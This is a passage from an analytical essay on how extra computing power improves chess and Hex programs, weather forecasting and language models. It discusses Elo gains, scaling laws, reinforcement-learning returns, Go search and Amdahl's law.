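Heinz pointed out that the matches were far too short to show whether the returns were constant. Thompson's had only 20 games each. If the deeper program scores 75 percent over 20 games, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent, which means a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. A match that short could not reveal a decline from 250 points per ply to 150. Heinz estimated that testing this would take at least 1,000 games per match.

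He then played 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. The gain from one extra ply was 169 points for seven plies against six and 137 for eight against seven, and it kept falling, to 84 for twelve against eleven. The decline from shallower to deeper searches was statistically significant at the 95 percent level, though the data could not show exactly how steep it was. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found the evidence somewhat stronger than Heinz had claimed.

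Later tests with much stronger programs showed the same decline. *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, reports matches between two copies of Komodo 9.3, one with twice as much thinking time as the other. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the experiment to Andreas Strangmüller and gives 3,000 games per match. The first doubling added 144 rating points and the eighth added 51. Together, the eight doublings multiplied thinking time by 256 and added 766 points. The gain from a tenfold increase fell from about 420 points at the shortest time limits to about 210 at the longest.

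The decline could mean that extra computation improves play less and less, or it could come from draws. Most players think that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so as programs get better, more of their games are drawn, even when one program does much more computing than the other. Many draws pull both sides' scores towards 50 percent, which shrinks the Elo difference. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, another TalkChess discussion, the tester Adam Hair called the shrinking gains an artefact for this reason. He had found that the decline was much smaller if he left draws out.

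Tests from October 2021 in rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* allow a rough check. They include Stockfish 14, one of the two strongest programs at the time, and Fruit 2.1, which is about 1,000 points weaker. Dividing the stronger side's wins by its losses ignores the draws.

| Match | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 6, 7 plies against 6 | 169 | 36% | 5.6 |
| Fritz 6, 12 plies against 11 | 84 | 52% | 3.0 |
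| Fruit 2.1, 2 seconds a move against 1 | 121 | 39% | 3.6 |
| Stockfish 14, 2 seconds against 1 | 38 | 84% | 5.2 |
| Stockfish 14, 16 seconds against 8 | 24 | 89% | 4.4 |

Doubling the time gains Fruit three times as many Elo points as it gains Stockfish. But if draws are excluded, the Stockfish copy with twice the time does better against its slower copy than the Fruit copy with twice the time does. So draws explain most of the difference between the two programs. They don't explain all of the decline for Fritz, whose wins per loss also fell by nearly half.

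Testers can change the Elo gain without changing the programs, because the number of draws depends partly on the starting positions. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, compares versions 17 and 14 with equal time. The newer version leads by 72 Elo points when games start from balanced positions and by 164 when one side starts with an advantage. The project prefers a measure based on pairs of games, in which the programs play the same opening twice and swap colours. On that scale the lead is about the same, at 205 from balanced positions and 221 from unbalanced ones.

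Diminishing returns also depend on the program. Guid and Bratko ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games and found that returns diminished differently depending on the kind of position and how well the program evaluated it. So a figure like 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing is an average over many programs, opponents and openings. Any one program usually gains more from such an increase when it starts with little time than when it starts with a lot.

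### Training against search

All these experiments vary inference compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, also varied training compute. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex suits such a study because it cannot end in a draw and because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so Jones knew the best possible performance.

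He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns a game by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had every pair play 1,024 games. For each board size, he then found the best rating any network reached with a given amount of training compute.

The curve starts flat, where training makes no difference and the networks play at random. It then rises by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levels off at perfect play. In the rising part, Jones says, a player with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time, though a slope of 500 points works out to 70 percent. He compares this to a lottery in which each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with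 twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. Learning Hex might amount to trying a number of strategies proportional to one's compute and keeping the best, though Jones calls the match a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

Adding one row and one column to a Hex board multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. Training to that level on a nine by nine board took one graphics card a little under three hours. If the pattern continued, an eleven by eleven board would take 49 times as much compute. Jones could predict the curves for larger boards from those for smaller ones, so the returns to training compute are regular enough to plan with, at least for Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar returns in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

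Jones's slope is about twice the historical figure for chess, but they measure different things. His is the gain from more training with a single method, in a game that cannot end in a draw and with a fixed amount of search per move. The chess figure averages over sixty years of different programs, most of which did not learn.

The finding most relevant to hardware parity is that training and search can replace each other. Jones let the trained networks examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. With ten times as much training compute, a network could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position. This surprised him, because search had seemed to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might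 meet.

Moravec's forecast assumes that human-level performance needs a particular speed, but in Hex the speed needed for a given level of skill depends on how much the network has been trained. A computer fifteen times slower can play equally well if its network gets ten times as much training, which only has to happen once, however many copies run. If other abilities work similarly, human-level AI could run on hardware well below parity, as long as its developers could do the extra training. Jones's evidence comes from small boards and small networks, so it is far from showing this.

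### Learned weather models

The relation between computing power and forecast accuracy has changed considerably since Thompson and colleagues measured it. Conventional forecasting programs calculate how air, heat and moisture move from one grid box to the next. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that instead learned to forecast from 39 years of weather data. It made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and was more accurate than the European weather centre's best conventional model on about 90 percent of the quantities DeepMind tested.

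Weather agencies adopted the approach quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its conventional one in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20 percent better on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. In December 2025 NOAA introduced a learned model based on GraphCast. NOAA said a 16-day forecast takes 0.3 percent of the computing resources its conventional global model uses, but the first version was worse at predicting the strength of tropical storms. Both agencies kept their conventional models running.

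On the trend line fitted by Thompson and colleagues, a 300-fold increase in computing power reduced the error in three-day forecasts by about 0.8 °F. NOAA's new model produces broadly comparable forecasts with 300 times less computing power. Anyone who used the trend line in 2020 to estimate the computing power needed for a better forecast would have overestimated it by a factor of hundreds, at least for the computation done for each forecast.

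Some of that computation now happens before the forecast. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 32 chips for about four weeks, the same chip time as 1.3 million one-minute forecasts. The training data came from decades of conventional simulation, in which the European centre used a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. Learned models still need a conventional system to estimate the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. They also have the same limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, because small errors at the start grow with either method. But once a learned model exists, an agency can run it on a few chips instead of the supercomputer the older method needed.

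## What more training compute buys in learned models

Like learned weather models, large language models get their abilities from training, the computation done before anyone uses them. They learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and researchers measure their error as *loss*. To calculate it, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse the sign, and average the results over many tokens. The loss would be ln 20, or about 3.0, for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20, and zero for a model that always gave it a probability of 1.

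### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, the amount of training text and the training compute. They trained models with as few as 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages. The loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities when the other two were not limiting performance.

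| Quantity | Loss is proportional to | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | *N*^−0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Tokens of text (*D*) | *D*^−0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Training compute (*C*), divided in the best way | *C*^−0.050 | 11% lower loss |

The trend for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. Networks with the same number of parameters performed about equally well whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. These experiments are better evidence about cause than the historical records of chess or weather forecasting, because the researchers deliberately varied the compute and kept the method the same.

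The exponent of 0.05 is very small. To halve the loss, compute has to rise by a factor *k* for which *k*^−0.05 = ½, so

*k* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

Under this law, a millionfold increase in compute halves the loss. If the loss starts at 6, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 400. After the increase, the loss is 3 and the probability is about 1 in 20. In the small model that Moravec sent to Hanson, a millionfold increase over twenty years was enough to go from an ordinary research computer to full AI.

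Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must eventually level off above zero, because nobody can predict a text perfectly. They found that two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, where the loss would be about 1.7. They guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, give or take an order of magnitude. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by a common estimate, more than twenty times as much, and later models have been better still. The guess relied on a view of how to divide compute between model size and text that soon turned out to be mistaken.

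### Bigger models or more text

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models. With ten times the compute, they advised training a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. The industry followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a later model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but developers trained both on about 300 billion tokens.

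Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that a model's size and the amount of text it trains on should grow in equal proportion. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the training schedule. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments made to a model during training, and the model does best if this decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and taken results partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues went up to 16 billion.

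They fitted this formula to their results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28.

The first term is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

To test their conclusion, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a larger model. The formula breaks down each model's loss by source.

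| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of text | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total by the formula | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little text. By the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have reached a loss of only about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. Guessing earns 25 percent on the test, and human experts average about 90. Some of Chinchilla's advantage may also come from a better method of adjusting its weights and more precise storage of its numbers.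 These two changes together helped in a small-scale test, but two large runs are too few to show how much they contributed.

Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a common rule of thumb. Under that rule, ten times the compute trains a model with 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the text. The formula is less certain for models far larger than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained. For a model with a trillion parameters, it gives an optimum of 94 trillion tokens, whereas their other two methods give 21 and 27 trillion.

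The rule also leaves out the compute a model uses after training. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, so developers of popular models have a reason to train small models for longer. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens has the same loss as one with 5.4 billion parameters trained on 367 billion. The smaller model takes slightly more compute to train, but after each has processed 200 billion tokens for its users, the smaller one has used 2.6 percent less compute in total.

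Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Producing a token with Chinchilla takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A graphics card at Moravec's level of parity, such as the RTX 5090, could in principle produce 750 tokens a second if it had enough memory to hold the model. The same card at full speed would take about 170 years to train Chinchilla and about 6,000 years to train GPT-4.

### Whether the returns are poor

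Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that admirers of these scaling laws have misread them. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Problems that computer scientists consider practical to solve rarely involve powers above three. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 brought an obvious improvement, but each also took about 70 times as much compute, and in most of life people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

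Ord and his opponents do not always mean the same thing by diminishing returns. Gwern notes in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns have diminished from the beginning, and that people who announce diminishing returns mean results worse than the known power law predicts. Ord objects to the power law itself, so his objection would stand even if every new model exactly matched its predictions.

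But the millionfold figure depends on measuring the loss from zero, and no model can get there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, writes the law with a floor, so that only the *excess* loss above the floor falls as a power of compute. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, with compute divided in the best way, the excess shrinks with an exponent of

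(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

Halving the excess then takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)) instead of a million times. A 70-fold increase, the size of the step between GPT models, would cut the excess almost in half.

Ord noticed that the curve for the DeepMind models bends away from a straight line, and took this to mean that their returns were even worse than a power law. But one would also expect a bend near a floor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had already halved the error with a million times the compute and would need another millionfold increase to halve it again. If the floor is near 1.7, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3.0, yet models with losses of 2.0 and 1.8 may still differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, suggesting that distance from the floor might be a better measure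 and that a small decrease in it could make a large practical difference.

A more serious problem with both calculations is that they measure a language model's loss, while its users care about how well it does useful tasks. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 3 percent lower than Gopher's, but its exam score was 7.6 percentage points higher. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks. Ord grants that real-world value may rise much faster than the technical measures. He thinks this explains why the developers were impressed, because a large company could afford even thousands of times more compute and the possible reward was a system that could do more than half of all human work. His argument is about progress per unit of compute, and on that narrower question he is right that each further gain has taken more compute than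 the last.

### Small gains on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a reason why usefulness might grow faster than accuracy. A long task has many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*t*. The longest task it can finish with a success rate *s* is therefore

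*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds of success | Steps at 80% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Because people are usually paid for their time, Sinha and colleagues argue that the length of the tasks a model can complete may be a better measure of its economic value than its scores on short questions.

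The arithmetic is correct, but it rebuts less of Ord's argument than it seems to. For an accurate model, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length ten times as long. But the formula doesn't show how the error rate depends on compute. If the error rate fell as slowly as the loss in Kaplan's law, doubling the task length would still take a million times the compute. If it fell as fast as the excess loss, doubling would take about 90 times the compute. Experiments are needed to determine which is closer.

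Sinha and colleagues ran a test that required almost no knowledge or planning. They gave a model a dictionary matching common five-letter words to numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested two families of open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, and the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than the smaller ones. Because they had at most four sizes in each family, they did not fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking.

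Accuracy also did not stay constant in the experiment, as the formula assumes it does. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below even odds within 15 turns, whereas at a steady 99 percent accuracy it would have taken 69. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the number of wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made afterwards, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before each answer did not have this problem, so the improvement came from using more compute to answer and not only from size.

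### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage used little compute until late 2024, when developers began using it to train models to reason at length.

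Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring its returns, a GPU-hour being one graphics chip working for an hour. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct answers, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

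*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the share at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*_mid brings 91 percent of the possible gain and a hundred times brings 99 percent. Because of this flattening, called saturation, another tenfold increase adds less than 1 percent of the possible gain.

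The performance ceiling depends on the training method. Computing the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Other popular adjustments only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that performed better in short runs had lower ceilings and did worse in long ones. Model size mattered most. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model in the same experiments overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

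Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run. It correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours, which is only twice the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits most runs about as well, because the plateau appears only late in training. Both predicted results well in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and less well in coding and planning. A run that stops before the plateau therefore gives little evidence of where the plateau is. The plateau is also specific to one model, one method and one set of problems, so it is not a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

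In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate how efficient reinforcement learning is.

1. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on a high-school mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent.
2. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent, or roughly half as far.
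3. Matching the first gain would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.
4. Earlier research suggests that 100 times as much pre-training, about one GPT generation, is worth 1,000 times as much computation at the time of answering.
5. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again, a gain of that size would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

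A similar chart for the next model, o3, supports the third step, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude. The fourth step is weaker. Ord credits the figure of 1,000 partly to Jones, but in Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search, so 100 times the training would replace about 225 times the search. Squaring 225 instead of 1,000 lowers the final figure from a million to about 50,000. Whichever figure is used, results from a board game are a poor guide to language models.

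Ord explains that such inefficient training was still worthwhile because scaling it up added little to the total compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for its Grok 4 model in 2025, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought there might be room for one or two more jumps that added little to the total.

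Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data are too thin to support the figure of 10,000. It notes that Ord took the slopes from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had mostly left unlabelled, and that a better method can change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a standard one. If OpenAI's methods have improved as much since o1, the factor of 10,000 drops to 100. Those experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did, so the lower figure is a possibility, not a measurement. This doesn't undermine Ord's general point, since Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on problems a model can already solve.

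### The supply of text

The scaling laws for pre-training assume that developers can always find more text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed grows with the square root of compute. A training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 80 trillion tokens, almost 60 times what Chinchilla used. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, including the benefit of training on some of it more than once. Under the same rule, that would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over a thousand times GPT-4's compute. Developers who train small models for longer than the rule recommends would run out sooner.

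A developer who runs out of training data can still use more compute, but only by training a larger model. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, a larger model reduces the second term but not the third, so the loss approaches a floor above 1.69. Gopher was already close to such a floor, though its developers had chosen to stop at 300 billion tokens.

Repeating text helps up to a point. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly used each document once, though they trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, and they warned that their results might not hold with more repetition. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as the same quantity of new text would. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. If four passes are nearly as good as four times the text, the square-root rule means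 that a fixed collection can support about 16 times as much compute, which is useful but only a little more than one order of magnitude.

There are large differences between subjects within these totals. Trillions of tokens of web pages do not help much with a skill that people rarely write about, which was part of Hanson's worry in 1998. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem, because a model learns from its own attempts. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the model went through about 53,000 mathematics problems several times and kept improving. But somebody has to supply the problems and a reliable way to check the answers, which is much easier for mathematics and programming than for, say, running a business.

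### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

In early 2025 OpenAI tested the pre-training law at great expense with GPT-4.5. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, training the model took more chips than any one of OpenAI's clusters had, and the company charged 10 to 15 times as much per token as for its standard model, GPT-4o. The results disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its main rival, Anthropic.

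GPT-4.5 may nevertheless have performed about as well as its compute predicted. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the returns to pre-training from eight Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months, so methods changed little between the smallest and the largest. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and its benchmark scores were on or above that trend. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had two years between the models to improve its methods, and those improvements could have made up for weaker returns to compute.

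Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably broke this pattern, yet it was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. The article's explanation is that reinforcement learning had become a better investment than pre-training. As a rough illustration, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitors were catching up, and it didn't have time to run the extra experiments and fix the extra training problems.

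GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the industry's largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller competitors. So models from different developers or years cannot be reliably ranked by the compute of their final training run, although that compute does predict the results when a developer trains larger and smaller versions of the same model.

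Compute still mattered, since the final training run is only part of what a developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final run was smaller. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering users. Moravec argued from his own experience that faster computers help researchers by letting them test more ideas. OpenAI's spending fits that argument, though it doesn't show how many of the improvements came from the extra experiments and how many from the people who designed them.

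Capabilities kept rising in 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model. The increase is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the period since September 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning with so little compute.

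That prediction is hard to check. There seems to be no public estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models of 2026. The rise in the index could come from larger training runs, better methods, more and better training problems, or models that reason for longer when they answer. Separating these causes would require knowing how much compute each developer used for experiments and the final run, and how well the same methods worked with less compute.

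## Problems where faster hardware helps little

Running the same method with more computation improves language models and programs that play chess or Hex, but for decades it hardly improved Go programs. Faster processors alone also do little to improve a weather forecast for a month ahead or to help a robot tidy an unfamiliar room. The causes differ, and the hardware-parity forecast depends on whether better methods can remove them.

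### Go before 2006

A program that searches every line of play to a depth of *d* plies must examine *b*^*d* positions, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a typical position. Making the computer ten times as fast therefore deepens the search by 1 / log₁₀ *b* plies. That is 0.65 of a ply in chess, which has about 35 legal moves per position, and 0.42 in Go, for which a common estimate is 250. If speed doubles every year, as Moravec assumed, a chess program can search one ply deeper after about five years and a Go program after about eight. Alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, reduces the number of positions to about its square root in the best case. This doubles the gain in depth for both games, so the ratio between them stays the same.

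Games of Go are also longer than games of chess. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives a typical length of 300 turns, compared with 57 for chess, and notes that an early stone can affect the outcome hundreds of moves later. Hafner (2002), in *Forget chess*, described how Go fascinated and frustrated AI specialists after computers had mastered chess. Michael Reiss, a London computer scientist who wrote one of the leading Go programs, estimated at the time that a computer would take about 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue did in chess in three seconds. Doing it in three seconds would require hardware about 3 × 10¹¹ times faster, or 38 years of yearly doubling.

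Even that much speed might not have been enough. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) compared several games by the size of the smallest tree of moves that would settle the result under perfect play.

| Game | Positions in the tree | Best programs in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10³² | Better than the best people |
| Othello | 10⁵⁸ | Better than the best people |
| Go-moku (five in a row), 15 × 15 board | 10⁸⁰ | Perfect |
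| Go, 9 × 9 board | 10⁸⁵ | Much weaker than people |
| Chess | 10¹²³ | At least as good as the best people |
| Go, 19 × 19 board | 10⁴⁰⁰ | Much weaker than people |

Go on the small board has a smaller game tree than chess, yet programs still played it badly. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that the main obstacle was evaluation, which means judging who is ahead in the positions where the search stops. Counting the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate in chess, but Go players score by surrounding territory, so a program has to judge which groups of stones will survive. The simplest rule counts each player's stones and the empty points next to only their stones. It works once every point is settled, which takes about 720 moves on the full board. People can foresee the result and stop after about 250.

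Go programmers therefore wrote elaborate rules about which stones were connected and which groups were safe. Opponents who knew a program's mistakes could exploit them repeatedly. In 1998 Janice Kim, a professional player, beat the program Handtalk after giving it more than twenty extra stones. Martin Müller, a Go programmer, beat Many Faces of Go after giving it twenty-nine.

According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, processor speeds were still doubling every two years in 2006, but the extra speed did not help the best Go programs because their algorithms scaled badly, if at all. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan had offered over $1 million for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. When its sponsorship ended, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of eleven stones or more.

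That year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that doesn't need an evaluation rule. The program plays the game to the end thousands of times from the current position, choosing moves partly at random, and counts how often each first move leads to a win. To decide which move to try next, it calculates a score for each one:

share of wins + *C* × √(ln *N* / *n*).

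Here *N* is the number of games simulated so far, *n* is the number that began with this move, and *C* is a constant. Suppose *C* is 0.5 and, out of 100 simulated games, move A has won 54 of 90 and move B has won 5 of 10. Move A scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 and move B scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. The program therefore tries B again, since ten games are too few to reject it. It uses the same calculation to choose replies, so it searches deepest where the play looks most promising.

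Before the change, the strongest programs ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server, a middling amateur level. A few years later, the program Zen had reached 4 dan, which was nine ranks higher and within the top 5 percent of the server's players. The new programs also improved with faster machines. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

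Some of this could support Moravec's argument. Researchers had tried random simulation in Go as early as 1993, and Bouzy and Cazenave reported in 2001 that a very simple program of this kind beat much more complex ones on the small board. Playing thousands of games to the end before each move takes a lot of computation, so faster machines probably made the idea worth pursuing. But hardware had improved for decades without much benefit to existing Go programs. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Reiss estimated that copying Deep Blue's approach in Go would take some 40 million times as much as AlphaGo used.

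### Work that cannot be divided

Since the mid-2000s, computers have become faster mostly by having more processors working side by side. This helps only with work that the processors can share. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severe the restriction is. If a fraction *s* of a program's work has to happen one step at a time and *n* processors divide the rest evenly, the program runs

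1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

times as fast as on one processor.

A program might take 100 minutes on one processor, with 5 of those minutes spent on work that cannot be divided among processors. With 20 processors, the other 95 minutes shrink to 4.75, so the program takes 9.75 minutes and runs about ten times as fast. With 4,096 processors, it takes 5.02 minutes. No number of processors can get it below 5 minutes, so it can never run more than 20 times as fast.

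On a card like the RTX 5090, which has 21,760 arithmetic units, such a program would run at less than a thousandth of the quoted speed if the undivided part ran on only one unit. A computer can run that part on a faster general-purpose processor, which reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

Moravec ran into a related problem in 1992, during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that made the Connection Machine. He told Hanson that he tried about six ways of fitting one of his robot programs onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The program combined sensor readings into a map, which required repeatedly lining up two grids of data. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He concluded that two workstations would have been cheaper and far more convenient, and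 he recalled that other users had found the same.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* explains that in tree search for Go, a single processor can use the result of each simulated game to choose the next, while processors working simultaneously have to start games without knowing one another's results. So for the same number of simulations, the parallel program usually plays worse. If every game started at once, the program could not build a tree.

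John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. In a physical simulation, the part of the work that can be split among processors grows with the level of detail, while the rest hardly changes. His group got speed-ups of more than 1,000 from 1,024 processors on three such problems. Gustafson's argument applies when a larger job is useful, but not when the same job has to finish sooner, as when a robot reaches for a falling cup.

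The brain's speed suggests that Amdahl's law is not a serious obstacle to human-level AI. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, yet people recognise a face or a word in about half a second, so the brain must do it in roughly a hundred steps, with enormous numbers of neurons working at once. Whatever method the brain uses, the work can be split into many parts that run at the same time. The same is true of artificial neural networks, since most of their work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is one reason they benefited so much from graphics chips.

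### Knowledge that nobody has supplied

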